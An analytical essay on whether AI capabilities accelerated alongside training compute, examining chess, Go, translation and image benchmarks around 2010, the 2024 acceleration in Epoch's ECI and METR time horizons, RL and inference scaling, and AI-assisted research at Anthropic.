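Chess has the longest good record of performance of any AI task. Elo ratings are based on the results of games, and a lead of 50 points means the stronger player should score about 57% of the points. The scale has no ceiling, so it could still be used to measure progress after programs passed the best humans in 1997.

Grace found that the best chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. The top rating on its list rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, then jumped in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that this jump equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate, and that no jump between 1984 and 2018 equaled ten years or more.

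Even the four-year jump came only partly from better software. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists also jumped around then with no change of hardware, so the new engine must account for some of the rise. The top ratings then barely moved until 2013, so chess shows, if anything, a pause around 2010.

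The later pace is harder to measure. Our World in Data (2024) has a yearly series of top ratings to 2023, but it is pieced together from different sources, with the figures up to 2019 copied by hand from a video. Other lists allow a rough calculation. On one of them, the best engine of 2013 was 256 points above the best of 2006 on equal hardware, which put it at about 3,150. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines now above 3,600. The gain is roughly 450 points in ten to thirteen years, or 35 to 45 a year. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, but a doubling of the old pace would go unnoticed only if the lists differed by several hundred points.

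So the best series spans 2010 and shows no acceleration. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading chess engines of 2010 used almost no training compute, so a large increase in it could hardly have sped up their progress. Programmers wrote the rules for judging a position, and the engine searched ahead as far as it could. Deep learning came to chess late. Constantin mentions Giraffe, a deep learning engine from 2015, whose rating of 2,412 was about the level of the late 1990s.

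### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one handicap stone is worth roughly one amateur grade. Grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Grace estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In the Ing Challenge, where each year's best program played trainee professionals, progress was slightly slower and very uneven. Programs gained four stones in one year and none in three other years.

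Go specialists describe a more abrupt change. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, says that progress was very slow until 2006. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that from about 2000 to 2006, Go programs could make little use of faster processors. In 2006 researchers found a method that could make better use of them, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many partly random games from the current position and gives more attention to the moves that have turned out well so far. With more processing power, it can play more games and estimate more accurately how good each move is.

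The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records wins by programs against professionals with a handicap of nine stones in 2008, seven in 2010, four in 2012 and three in 2013. The handicap fell by six stones in five years, or 1.2 a year. The leading program on a popular Go server reached 3 dan in 2010 and 6 dan in 2012. None of these results suggests a break in 2010.

The 2006 break is probably real, even though Grace found steady progress of one stone a year. Grace's long-run figure rests partly on programmers' guesses about how strong early programs were, and the early matches are hard to interpret. As late as 1998, strong players could beat programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones. A thirty-year average can also include both a slow period and a fast one. But the data are too poor to say how much faster progress became after 2006.

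A second break came with neural networks, which Go programmers began to adopt in late 2014. In October 2015, Zen, then the Computer Olympiad champion, lost a match 3–1 to a strong German amateur. That same month, AlphaGo beat the European champion, a professional, 5–0. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In early 2017, an improved version won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a newer version won 89 of 100 games in October 2017 against the one that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. That margin is worth about 360 Elo points.

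AlphaGo was clearly far better than other programs of its day, but it was less clearly ahead of the longer trend. If the handicap programs needed against professionals had shrunk by 1.2 stones a year from three stones in mid-2013, it would have reached zero by about the end of 2015, almost exactly when AlphaGo played a professional without one. Programs had fallen behind that trend in 2014 and 2015, and AlphaGo caught up with it and then passed it. AlphaGo also had far more hardware. It used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs for its match in October 2015, while a leading program played an event in November 2014 on two-core laptops. Constantin cites the researcher Miles Brundage, who argued that AlphaGo was not such a surprise given its hardware, its data and the effort behind it.

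AlphaGo, though, is the clearest case of compute and capability surging together. Sevilla and colleagues date their possible jump in large-scale training to the same system. But AlphaGo came five years after the 2010 break in training compute.

### Translation and other language tasks

Researchers were scoring machine translation automatically before 2010, but the available scores are probably not a good test of whether progress changed around then. The usual measure, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and compares short runs of words in the program's output with a human translation. By Constantin's figures, the top score for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the top score for Chinese to English rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Programs almost certainly did not get worse at Arabic. More likely, the scores come from different contests with different texts, and BLEU scores mean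 little across different texts.

Some comparisons of translation systems use a shared basis, but they cover short periods. Grace reports one between 2008 and 2009, in which most of the groups that entered both years improved. It ends too early to show a break in 2010. The big change in methods came in 2016, when Google switched to a neural network for translation. Constantin could not tell from BLEU, the standard measure, whether this was an advance, but human raters judged the new translations 60% to 87% better. So if translation had a break, it was probably in 2016.

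Constantin also looked at smaller language tasks and found no sign that deep learning had beaten the existing trend by early 2017. Question answering jumped in about 2006, years before anyone used neural networks for it, and then improved steadily. Programs that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing improved steadily for a decade, and the best of them didn't use deep learning. Grace's figures for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammar, show accuracy rising slowly from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. The figures end there, so they can't be used to measure progress after the break.

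Grace's survey is generally weak evidence on this question because it came out in 2013, only about three years after the break in training compute. It found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy across machine learning, with faster progress only in some vision tasks. AI Impacts later added a note that observers had generally seen more progress in machine learning by 2017.

### Why no index reaches back to 2010

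All this matters more because no single measure of AI capability covers the whole period, and one would be hard to build now. The Epoch Capabilities Index starts more than a decade too late.

One problem is that benchmarks don't last long enough to show whether the trend in capabilities also broke around 2010. ImageNet's classification contest ran for eight years. The better of two people who had practised the task got 5.1% of the photographs wrong, and programs beat that error rate in 2015. In 2017 the winning error rate fell below 2.5%, and the organisers retired the contest. By then there was also little room left for improvement on Switchboard.

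Statisticians can join short benchmarks into a long series only if some systems have taken more than one of them. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, the overlaps show how hard each benchmark is compared with the others. General-purpose models make this easy, because one model can attempt hundreds of tests. In 2010 each system did one job, such as playing chess or recognising speech, so nothing connects scores from different domains. In 2017, Constantin looked for measures of progress across domains and found none.

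Human performance is not a reliable common scale for comparing progress across tasks, because the time programs take to cross the human range depends on the width of that range as well as the speed of progress. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the contest without training, and their median accuracy was 81%. Programs went from that level to the level of a trained person in three years, from 2012 to 2015. In Go, programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to better than the best player. But the human range is much wider in Go, where people spend their lives practising, than in naming photographs, which hardly anyone practises.

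The remaining option is to average the separate fields. This would require deciding how many Elo points equal one point of word error, and whether the average showed a break in 2010 would depend on that choice.

### The verdict, domain by domain

In fields where progress sped up, it tended to do so when researchers adopted deep learning: about 2011 in speech, 2012 in image recognition, 2015 in Go and perhaps 2016 in translation. The growth rate of training compute could change at a single date because Sevilla and colleagues counted only systems that learn from data, whatever their field. Because fields adopted deep learning at different times, a general index of capabilities for those years, if one existed, might well show a gradual acceleration through the 2010s rather than a sudden break.

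| Domain | Pace before | Pace after | Break near 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Error fell about 2% a year, 2004–2012 | About 16% a year, 2012–2017 | Clear, in about 2011, but no faster than the late 1990s |
| Image recognition | Error fell 9% a year, 2010–2011 only | 33% a year, 2012–2017 | Probable, in 2012; size unknown |
| Handwritten digits | Almost no progress, 2003–2008 | Error fell from 0.39% to 0.23%, 2008–2013 | Weak; a gain of 16 digits |
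| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | Flat to 2013, then roughly 35 to 45 a year | None |
| Go | Slow until 2006, then about 1.2 stones a year | Past the best humans by 2017 | None; earlier (2006) and later (2015–2016) |
| Translation | Scores not comparable | Better by human ratings in 2016 | Untestable; possibly later |
| General capability | No index | No index until December 2021 | Untestable |

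## Did capabilities break later, in 2024 or after?

General indexes of AI capability start too late to test for a break in 2010, but they cover 2024, and most rose faster after it than before. Training compute showed no such acceleration, so the mismatch of 2010 seems to have recurred in reverse. That may be too simple, because around 2024 developers began using a lot of computing power for things that the usual training compute series barely captures.

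### How to read a slope on the two main scales

The ECI uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability θ, and each test gets a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get half the questions right, and *a* determines how steeply the score rises with ability. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI gives this formula for a mathematics index that it scaled to match the ECI. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

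Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI stretches the scale until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Other anchors would change the number of points per year but not the ratio between two slopes. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. (Whether equal numbers of points mean equal amounts of capability is a separate problem.)

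The other main scale comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success. A curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

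where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and β measures how sharply success falls with each doubling of task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. It is shorter than *h* by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), so the two horizons grow at the same rate unless β changes.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so doubling time is the natural measure of their growth. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes in August 2025. That is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months.

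### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the successive record scores among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line had a better BIC than a straight line, 47.0 against 50.4, and it also did better in about 80% of resampled datasets. In METR's time-horizon data, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

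Only six of the 17 record scores come before the bend, fewer than the ten that Epoch AI required on each side when it searched the compute data for a break. Progress across those six was also very uneven. The best score rose from 104.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, and then by only 1.5 points over the next thirteen months. The rate of 8 points a year before the bend is an average of this fast rise and the near-stop that followed. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 82 to 110), so the early rise may have been slower than it looks. If it was as fast as the scores suggest, then 2024 looks rather like the end of a pause, as in speech recognition after 2012.

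In April 2026 Epoch AI revisited the question with more measures and more curves. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Form | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new pace or both |
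| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break if that has the lower BIC | A break at an unknown date |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
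| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Runs off to infinity at date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by their rolling six-month forecasts. The first forecasts used as few as four or five results. To see how fragile the rankings were, it dropped observations in turn and checked whether another curve took first place. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

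Three of the four measures accelerated. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best overall, with reasoning models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which has a short early record. Models can't use outside tools on WeirdML V2, and developers have not been training them to work without tools.

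The newest figures show much the same pattern. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, but the bend in the ECI falls five months earlier, and its 90% interval ends in August. This is partly because a bent line can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach a higher level in time. On the day of the release, the trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A bend in the spring of 2024 is therefore roughly what one would expect if reasoning models had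 caused the entire acceleration.

But non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Their best score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next eleven months or slightly less, to GPT-4.5, a rate of about 11 points a year. A single line through all of these models gives 6 points a year and hides the change. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so the early period may not have been as flat as it looks, but something other than reasoning probably contributed to the acceleration in 2024 as well.

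Epoch AI also cautions that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and both are unusually easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Revenue may be a broader measure, and its growth has also sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth of frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. However, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, without either company having to grow faster than before.

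Time horizons are becoming a poor guide to the latest models. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, half the original seven. By then, METR had more than doubled the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Even so, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that a horizon of 12 hours is close to the most METR can measure. Higher estimates rely on extrapolation, such as the 87 hours that *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* gives for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that public models' usefulness for AI research is rising rapidly and getting harder to measure.

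### What the inputs did in 2024

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which has used most of the compute, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Total frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and no published fit shows that growth speeding up in 2024. Growth in pre-training compute can't have sped up much either, because other stages have taken a rising share of the total.

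Growth in training compute may well have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, a threefold rise in 29 months. At fivefold growth a year, the rise would have been nearly fiftyfold. Even if the GPT-5 estimate is three times too low, the rise was far smaller than that. OpenAI's flagship models improved a great deal despite this modest increase. xAI kept up the old pace with Grok 4, which used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored about three points lower on the ECI.

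OpenAI and its rivals put much of their extra effort into reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how fast RL compute grew. Companies publish very little about it, so Ord works from OpenAI charts with no numbers on their axes. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and GPT-5's results fit a further tenfold increase, which would make a hundredfold increase in less than a year. Over the whole period up to October 2025, Ord estimates that RL compute grew something like a millionfold.

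The training compute series includes RL, but would hardly have shown this. Write *P* for pre-training compute and *r* for RL compute as a fraction of it, so that

total training compute = *P*(1 + *r*).

Ord's illustration has *r* at 0.01 for o1 and 0.1 for o3, and a chart from xAI suggests about 1 for Grok 4. As *r* goes from 0.01 to 1, RL compute grows a hundredfold and the total merely doubles. A doubling is about five months of ordinary growth in frontier training compute. (Outsiders disagree about where Grok 4 belongs. Epoch AI's estimate of its total allows for any *r* from 0.1 to 1.)

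The series leaves out inference compute, which a finished model uses to produce its answers. Reasoning models use much more of it because they write out long chains of working. In another October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the benefit of longer working from the benefit of RL itself. Ord compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes to be the model it started from. Ord draws a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of working and measures how far the older model falls below it at the same length. That gap is the gain from RL, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing up to 30 times as much.

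Longer working accounted for 28 of the 34 percentage points gained on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. It accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 92% on a mock mathematics olympiad. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to longer working, but they compared the old model with the new model's "no-thinking" mode, which still wrote about twice as much as the old model. Ord's method also has a flaw, because it assumes a straight line even though a score can't go above 100%, so the 92% is probably too high. Ord reports that other plausible curves still attribute the larger share to longer working.

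| Input | Growth around 2024 and 2025 | Place in the training compute series |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | About fivefold a year, with no visible acceleration | All of it |
| RL compute | About a hundredfold from o1 to GPT-5 | Included, but tiny at first |
| Inference compute per answer | Up to 30-fold from one Claude model to the next | Left out |

So did capabilities break without any break in inputs, or did the inputs simply move? A good deal favours the second reading. RL and long answers arrived at about the right time, and the clearest gains came on the kinds of problem that suit them. The sizes are plausible as well. By Ord's rough exchange rates, a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training, which is the usual step from one numbered GPT model to the next. The step from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to GPT-4 was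 worth about 21 ECI points. By August 2025, reasoning models were about 12 points above where the older trend would have been. The extra compute could therefore account for the whole of the acceleration. (This is a very loose calculation, since GPT-4 also had better methods and data behind it.)

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to counting every increase in tokens as extra input. A model will write more for an eight-hour job than for a one-hour job, just as a person would work longer. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. This matters more for the time horizon, where the tasks get longer, than for Ord's three benchmarks, where both models answered the same questions. It also means that the growth in a company's total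 inference bill can't all be counted as spending to raise scores.

The relation between inputs and capabilities changed along with the inputs themselves. Anyone could have let GPT-4 run 30 times as long in 2023, but models of that kind made poor use of the extra time. RL taught them to use it, at a cost that was trivial at first, and so raised the return on inference compute, an input that was already available. Neither RL nor longer running times obviously explains why ordinary models began improving faster in the spring of 2024. Better data and training methods are the natural candidates, but outsiders have little evidence.

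### Growth from a low base

If RL compute caused much of the acceleration, the acceleration may not last. RL compute could grow a millionfold only because it started at about a millionth of pre-training compute or less. Ord argues that this growth required relatively little extra compute and can't happen again. When *r* is 1, another tenfold increase in RL compute takes the total from 2*P* to 11*P*, a factor of 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten, and another millionfold increase would multiply it by about a million.

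RL also appears to be an inefficient use of compute once it is no longer cheap. In OpenAI's charts, raising a score on a competition mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord thought in October 2025 that there might be room for one more tenfold increase in RL compute beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Companies could still get better answers by letting the model work longer, but they would pay for the extra compute every time somebody used it.

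Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't for long grow much faster than the whole training budget, which means something like fivefold a year instead of a hundredfold. If RL compute had been the main factor sustaining the faster pace of progress, the ECI should have begun to flatten during 2026, but it hadn't by June. The record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, slightly above the trend of the previous two years. Perhaps RL had more room to grow than Ord believed, companies paid for models to work for much longer, or something else had started contributing.

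### A second acceleration, in late 2025?

One possible cause of a later break is AI doing AI research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

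The main estimate is that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Almost all of the earlier period came after the 2024 bend, so this would be a second acceleration.

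METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative, so readers can't check most of the case for an acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

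The public ECI gives a similar result, and it depends heavily on the end date. From September 2024 to October 2025 the record rose by 12.8 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 it rose by 18.2 a year, 1.4 times as fast. But no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and 1 September 2026, and including those months lowers the rate to 13.5, which leaves almost no acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Those models are the right ones for judging what the company can now build, but they can make the curve artificially steep if its older points are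 dated by release and its newest are not.

If METR is right, the input that changed is research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how large the change would have to be. Progress in capabilities depends on training compute and on better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace; Cotra allows for two to three. Better methods in turn require labour and compute for experiments. If those matter equally and only labour increases, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, and twice as fast takes four times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten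 times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Using ten times the labour to double the pace would be very expensive if people did the work. AI agents do it instead, and they run on inference compute inside the company. The training compute series excludes both this compute and the compute that customers use.

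## How can inputs accelerate without a matching change in capabilities?

Inputs missing from the training compute series may explain much of the 2024 acceleration. They do less to explain the earlier mismatch, when growth in training compute sped up around 2010 but progress clearly sped up in only a few fields. To explain that, we have to compare how much capability a given increase in compute produced before and after the break.

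A simple model is

*K* = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C* × *E*),

where *K* is a capability measure, *C* is training compute and *E* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields with the methods of the day. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, *E* doubles. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the product *C* × *E* effective compute, because better methods work like a bigger budget. The coefficient *b* is the return to compute, meaning the gain in *K* for each factor of ten in effective compute. Capability therefore rises each year by

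*b* × (growth of *C* + growth of *E*),

with both growth rates in OOM a year.

Around 2010, growth in training compute, *C*, rose from about 0.17 to 0.63 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. If efficiency stayed constant, capability should have grown 3.7 times as fast after the break. If efficiency improved by 0.5 OOM a year throughout, roughly tripling each year, growth in effective compute rose from 0.67 to 1.13 OOM a year, and capability should have grown only 1.7 times as fast.

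| Efficiency growth throughout (OOM a year) | Effective compute growth, before and after | Expected speed-up in capability | Fall in *b* that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 and 0.63 | 3.7 times | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.88 | 2.1 times | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 1.13 | 1.7 times | 41% |
| 1.0 | 1.17 and 1.63 | 1.4 times | 28% |

Steady efficiency growth therefore makes the break proportionally smaller but can't remove it. A speed-up of 1.4 or 1.7 times would be easy to miss in records as noisy as those from around 2010. If the slope didn't change, either *b* fell or the growth rate of efficiency fell by 0.46 OOM a year. If efficiency was growing more slowly than that to begin with, the second would require methods to have got worse.

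(Image and speech recognition, at least, did speed up by as much as the model implies.)

### Falling returns

The model already allows for what people often mean by falling returns to compute, because each equal step in *K* takes ten times as much compute as the last. When compute grows exponentially, these steps still arrive at a steady pace, and that pace rises if compute grows faster. For the 2010 break in compute not to show up in *K*, *b* itself would have to have fallen.

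*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimated how much performance improved with computing power in five fields. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. It improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of protein structure by 6.7 points out of 100. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance.

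These figures probably overstate the contribution of compute. Algorithms and hardware improved together for decades, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected only about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed.

Chess is also a poor example of the mismatch. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power of chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year, or 0.14 OOM, about as fast as chips improved. At 242 points per OOM, this accounts for 34 of the 38 points that programs gained each year. If their computing power had grown by 0.63 OOM a year after 2010, the same return would have produced about 150 points a year. The long-run average could hide some change in pace, but it doesn't suggest a break like the one in training compute. The model implies steady progress in chess if compute grew steadily.

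Oil exploration shows how an acceleration in computing could fail to speed up progress. At BP, ten times as much computing raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, but with computing held constant the share fell by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. BP therefore had to roughly double its computing each year to keep the share constant. Something similar could happen in AI if people keep replacing solved problems with harder ones. It couldn't happen on a test like ImageNet, where the photographs stay the same.

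*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) found that computation on ImageNet rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from the seventh to the fourteenth. Halving the error therefore took about 512 (2⁹) times as much computation. In theory it could take much less. At best, error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the network also has to grow in proportion to the data, computation rises 16-fold.

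If halving the error takes 512 times as much compute, the error would halve every 16 years at compute's pre-2010 growth rate and every 4.3 years at the later rate. Whether returns fall depends on how *K* is measured. If *K* is the logarithm of the error, *b* is constant, because each halving takes the same multiple of compute. If *K* is measured in percentage points, *b* keeps shrinking, because cutting the error from 40% to 20% gains 20 points and the next 512-fold increase in compute gains only 10.

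Returns also differ enormously between tasks. Thompson and colleagues estimated computation from the hardware that developers used, and found an exponent of 7.7 for answering questions about a text but around 50 for detecting objects in images. With an exponent of 50, compute growth of 0.63 OOM a year cuts the error by less than 3% a year, so a break in compute would be very hard to see in a field like that.

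Fixing the method and varying the compute directly tests whether *b* is falling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. After they subtracted the prediction error that no model could avoid, the remainder followed a power law, falling by about 19% for each tenfold increase in compute. If returns were falling on the log scale, the curve would flatten.

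There is also reason to think *b* rose around 2010. Thompson and colleagues simulate a problem in which only ten of 1,000 possible variables matter. A small model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one learns quickly and then stops improving. A model with all 1,000 keeps improving but needs 1,500 examples to do as well as a model with exactly the right ten does with 15. Before deep learning, people who built vision and speech systems chose many of the variables by hand, so their systems were often like the small model and would have gained little from extra compute. Deep networks could use the extra compute, which may be why developers started buying so much more of it. This also makes a general fall in returns at that date hard to believe.

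### More researchers, same pace

Economists have a similar puzzle about research itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers here is an effective number, calculated by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by about the same factor.

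What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and the studies that followed it. Corn and soybean yields grew no faster even though research effort rose at least sixfold. Cotton and wheat were exceptions, because for long periods their yields kept growing at a constant rate with roughly constant effort.

In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu applied the same method to machine learning. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of people who published in each area and progress by results on benchmarks, including 56 in computer vision. Effort in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress didn't visibly speed up. Language processing and machine learning on graphs showed the same pattern.

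In the capability model, researchers mainly raise *E*. If every improvement takes more work than the last, a tenfold increase in researchers may be just enough to keep efficiency growing at its old rate. Besiroglu's result could explain why efficiency growth didn't speed up, but not why extra compute would have failed to help. An author count is also a crude measure of effort, since it counts a student who wrote one paper the same as someone who published for a whole career.

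Bloom and colleagues' conclusion depends on measuring progress as a percentage. The OECD notes that constant research effort on crops has produced constant absolute gains in yield, which critics do not regard as a decline. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year, which is 10% growth when there are ten recipes but 1% when there are 100. The reply is that research tools also improve, so in standard growth models the same number of researchers should sustain a constant percentage rate, and the data contradict this. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* still rejects Bloom and colleagues' explanation.

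The dispute is even harder to settle for AI, because progress that looks steady when measured by accuracy does not look steady when measured by log error. It would help to know how much compute each year's best methods needed to reach the same result. If the mismatch arose because research got harder, that amount should have fallen at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew rapidly.

### Efficiency growth that stayed the same

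Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made this kind of measurement for image recognition from 2012 onwards. They retrained successive networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training when it was within half a per cent of its final accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, used data on more than a hundred vision models and found that efficiency doubled every nine months.

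Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the choice of target. Epoch AI explains that an old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods appear to save little. The old method might never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown's method also leaves out the largest gains, because it measures progress only after some system has reached the target. It therefore excludes AlexNet's improvement over earlier programs, which might have needed vastly more compute to do as well.

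For language models, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. To find out where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most had saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the individual savings came to a factor of 21.7, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM. When tested in combination, all the improvements reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9.

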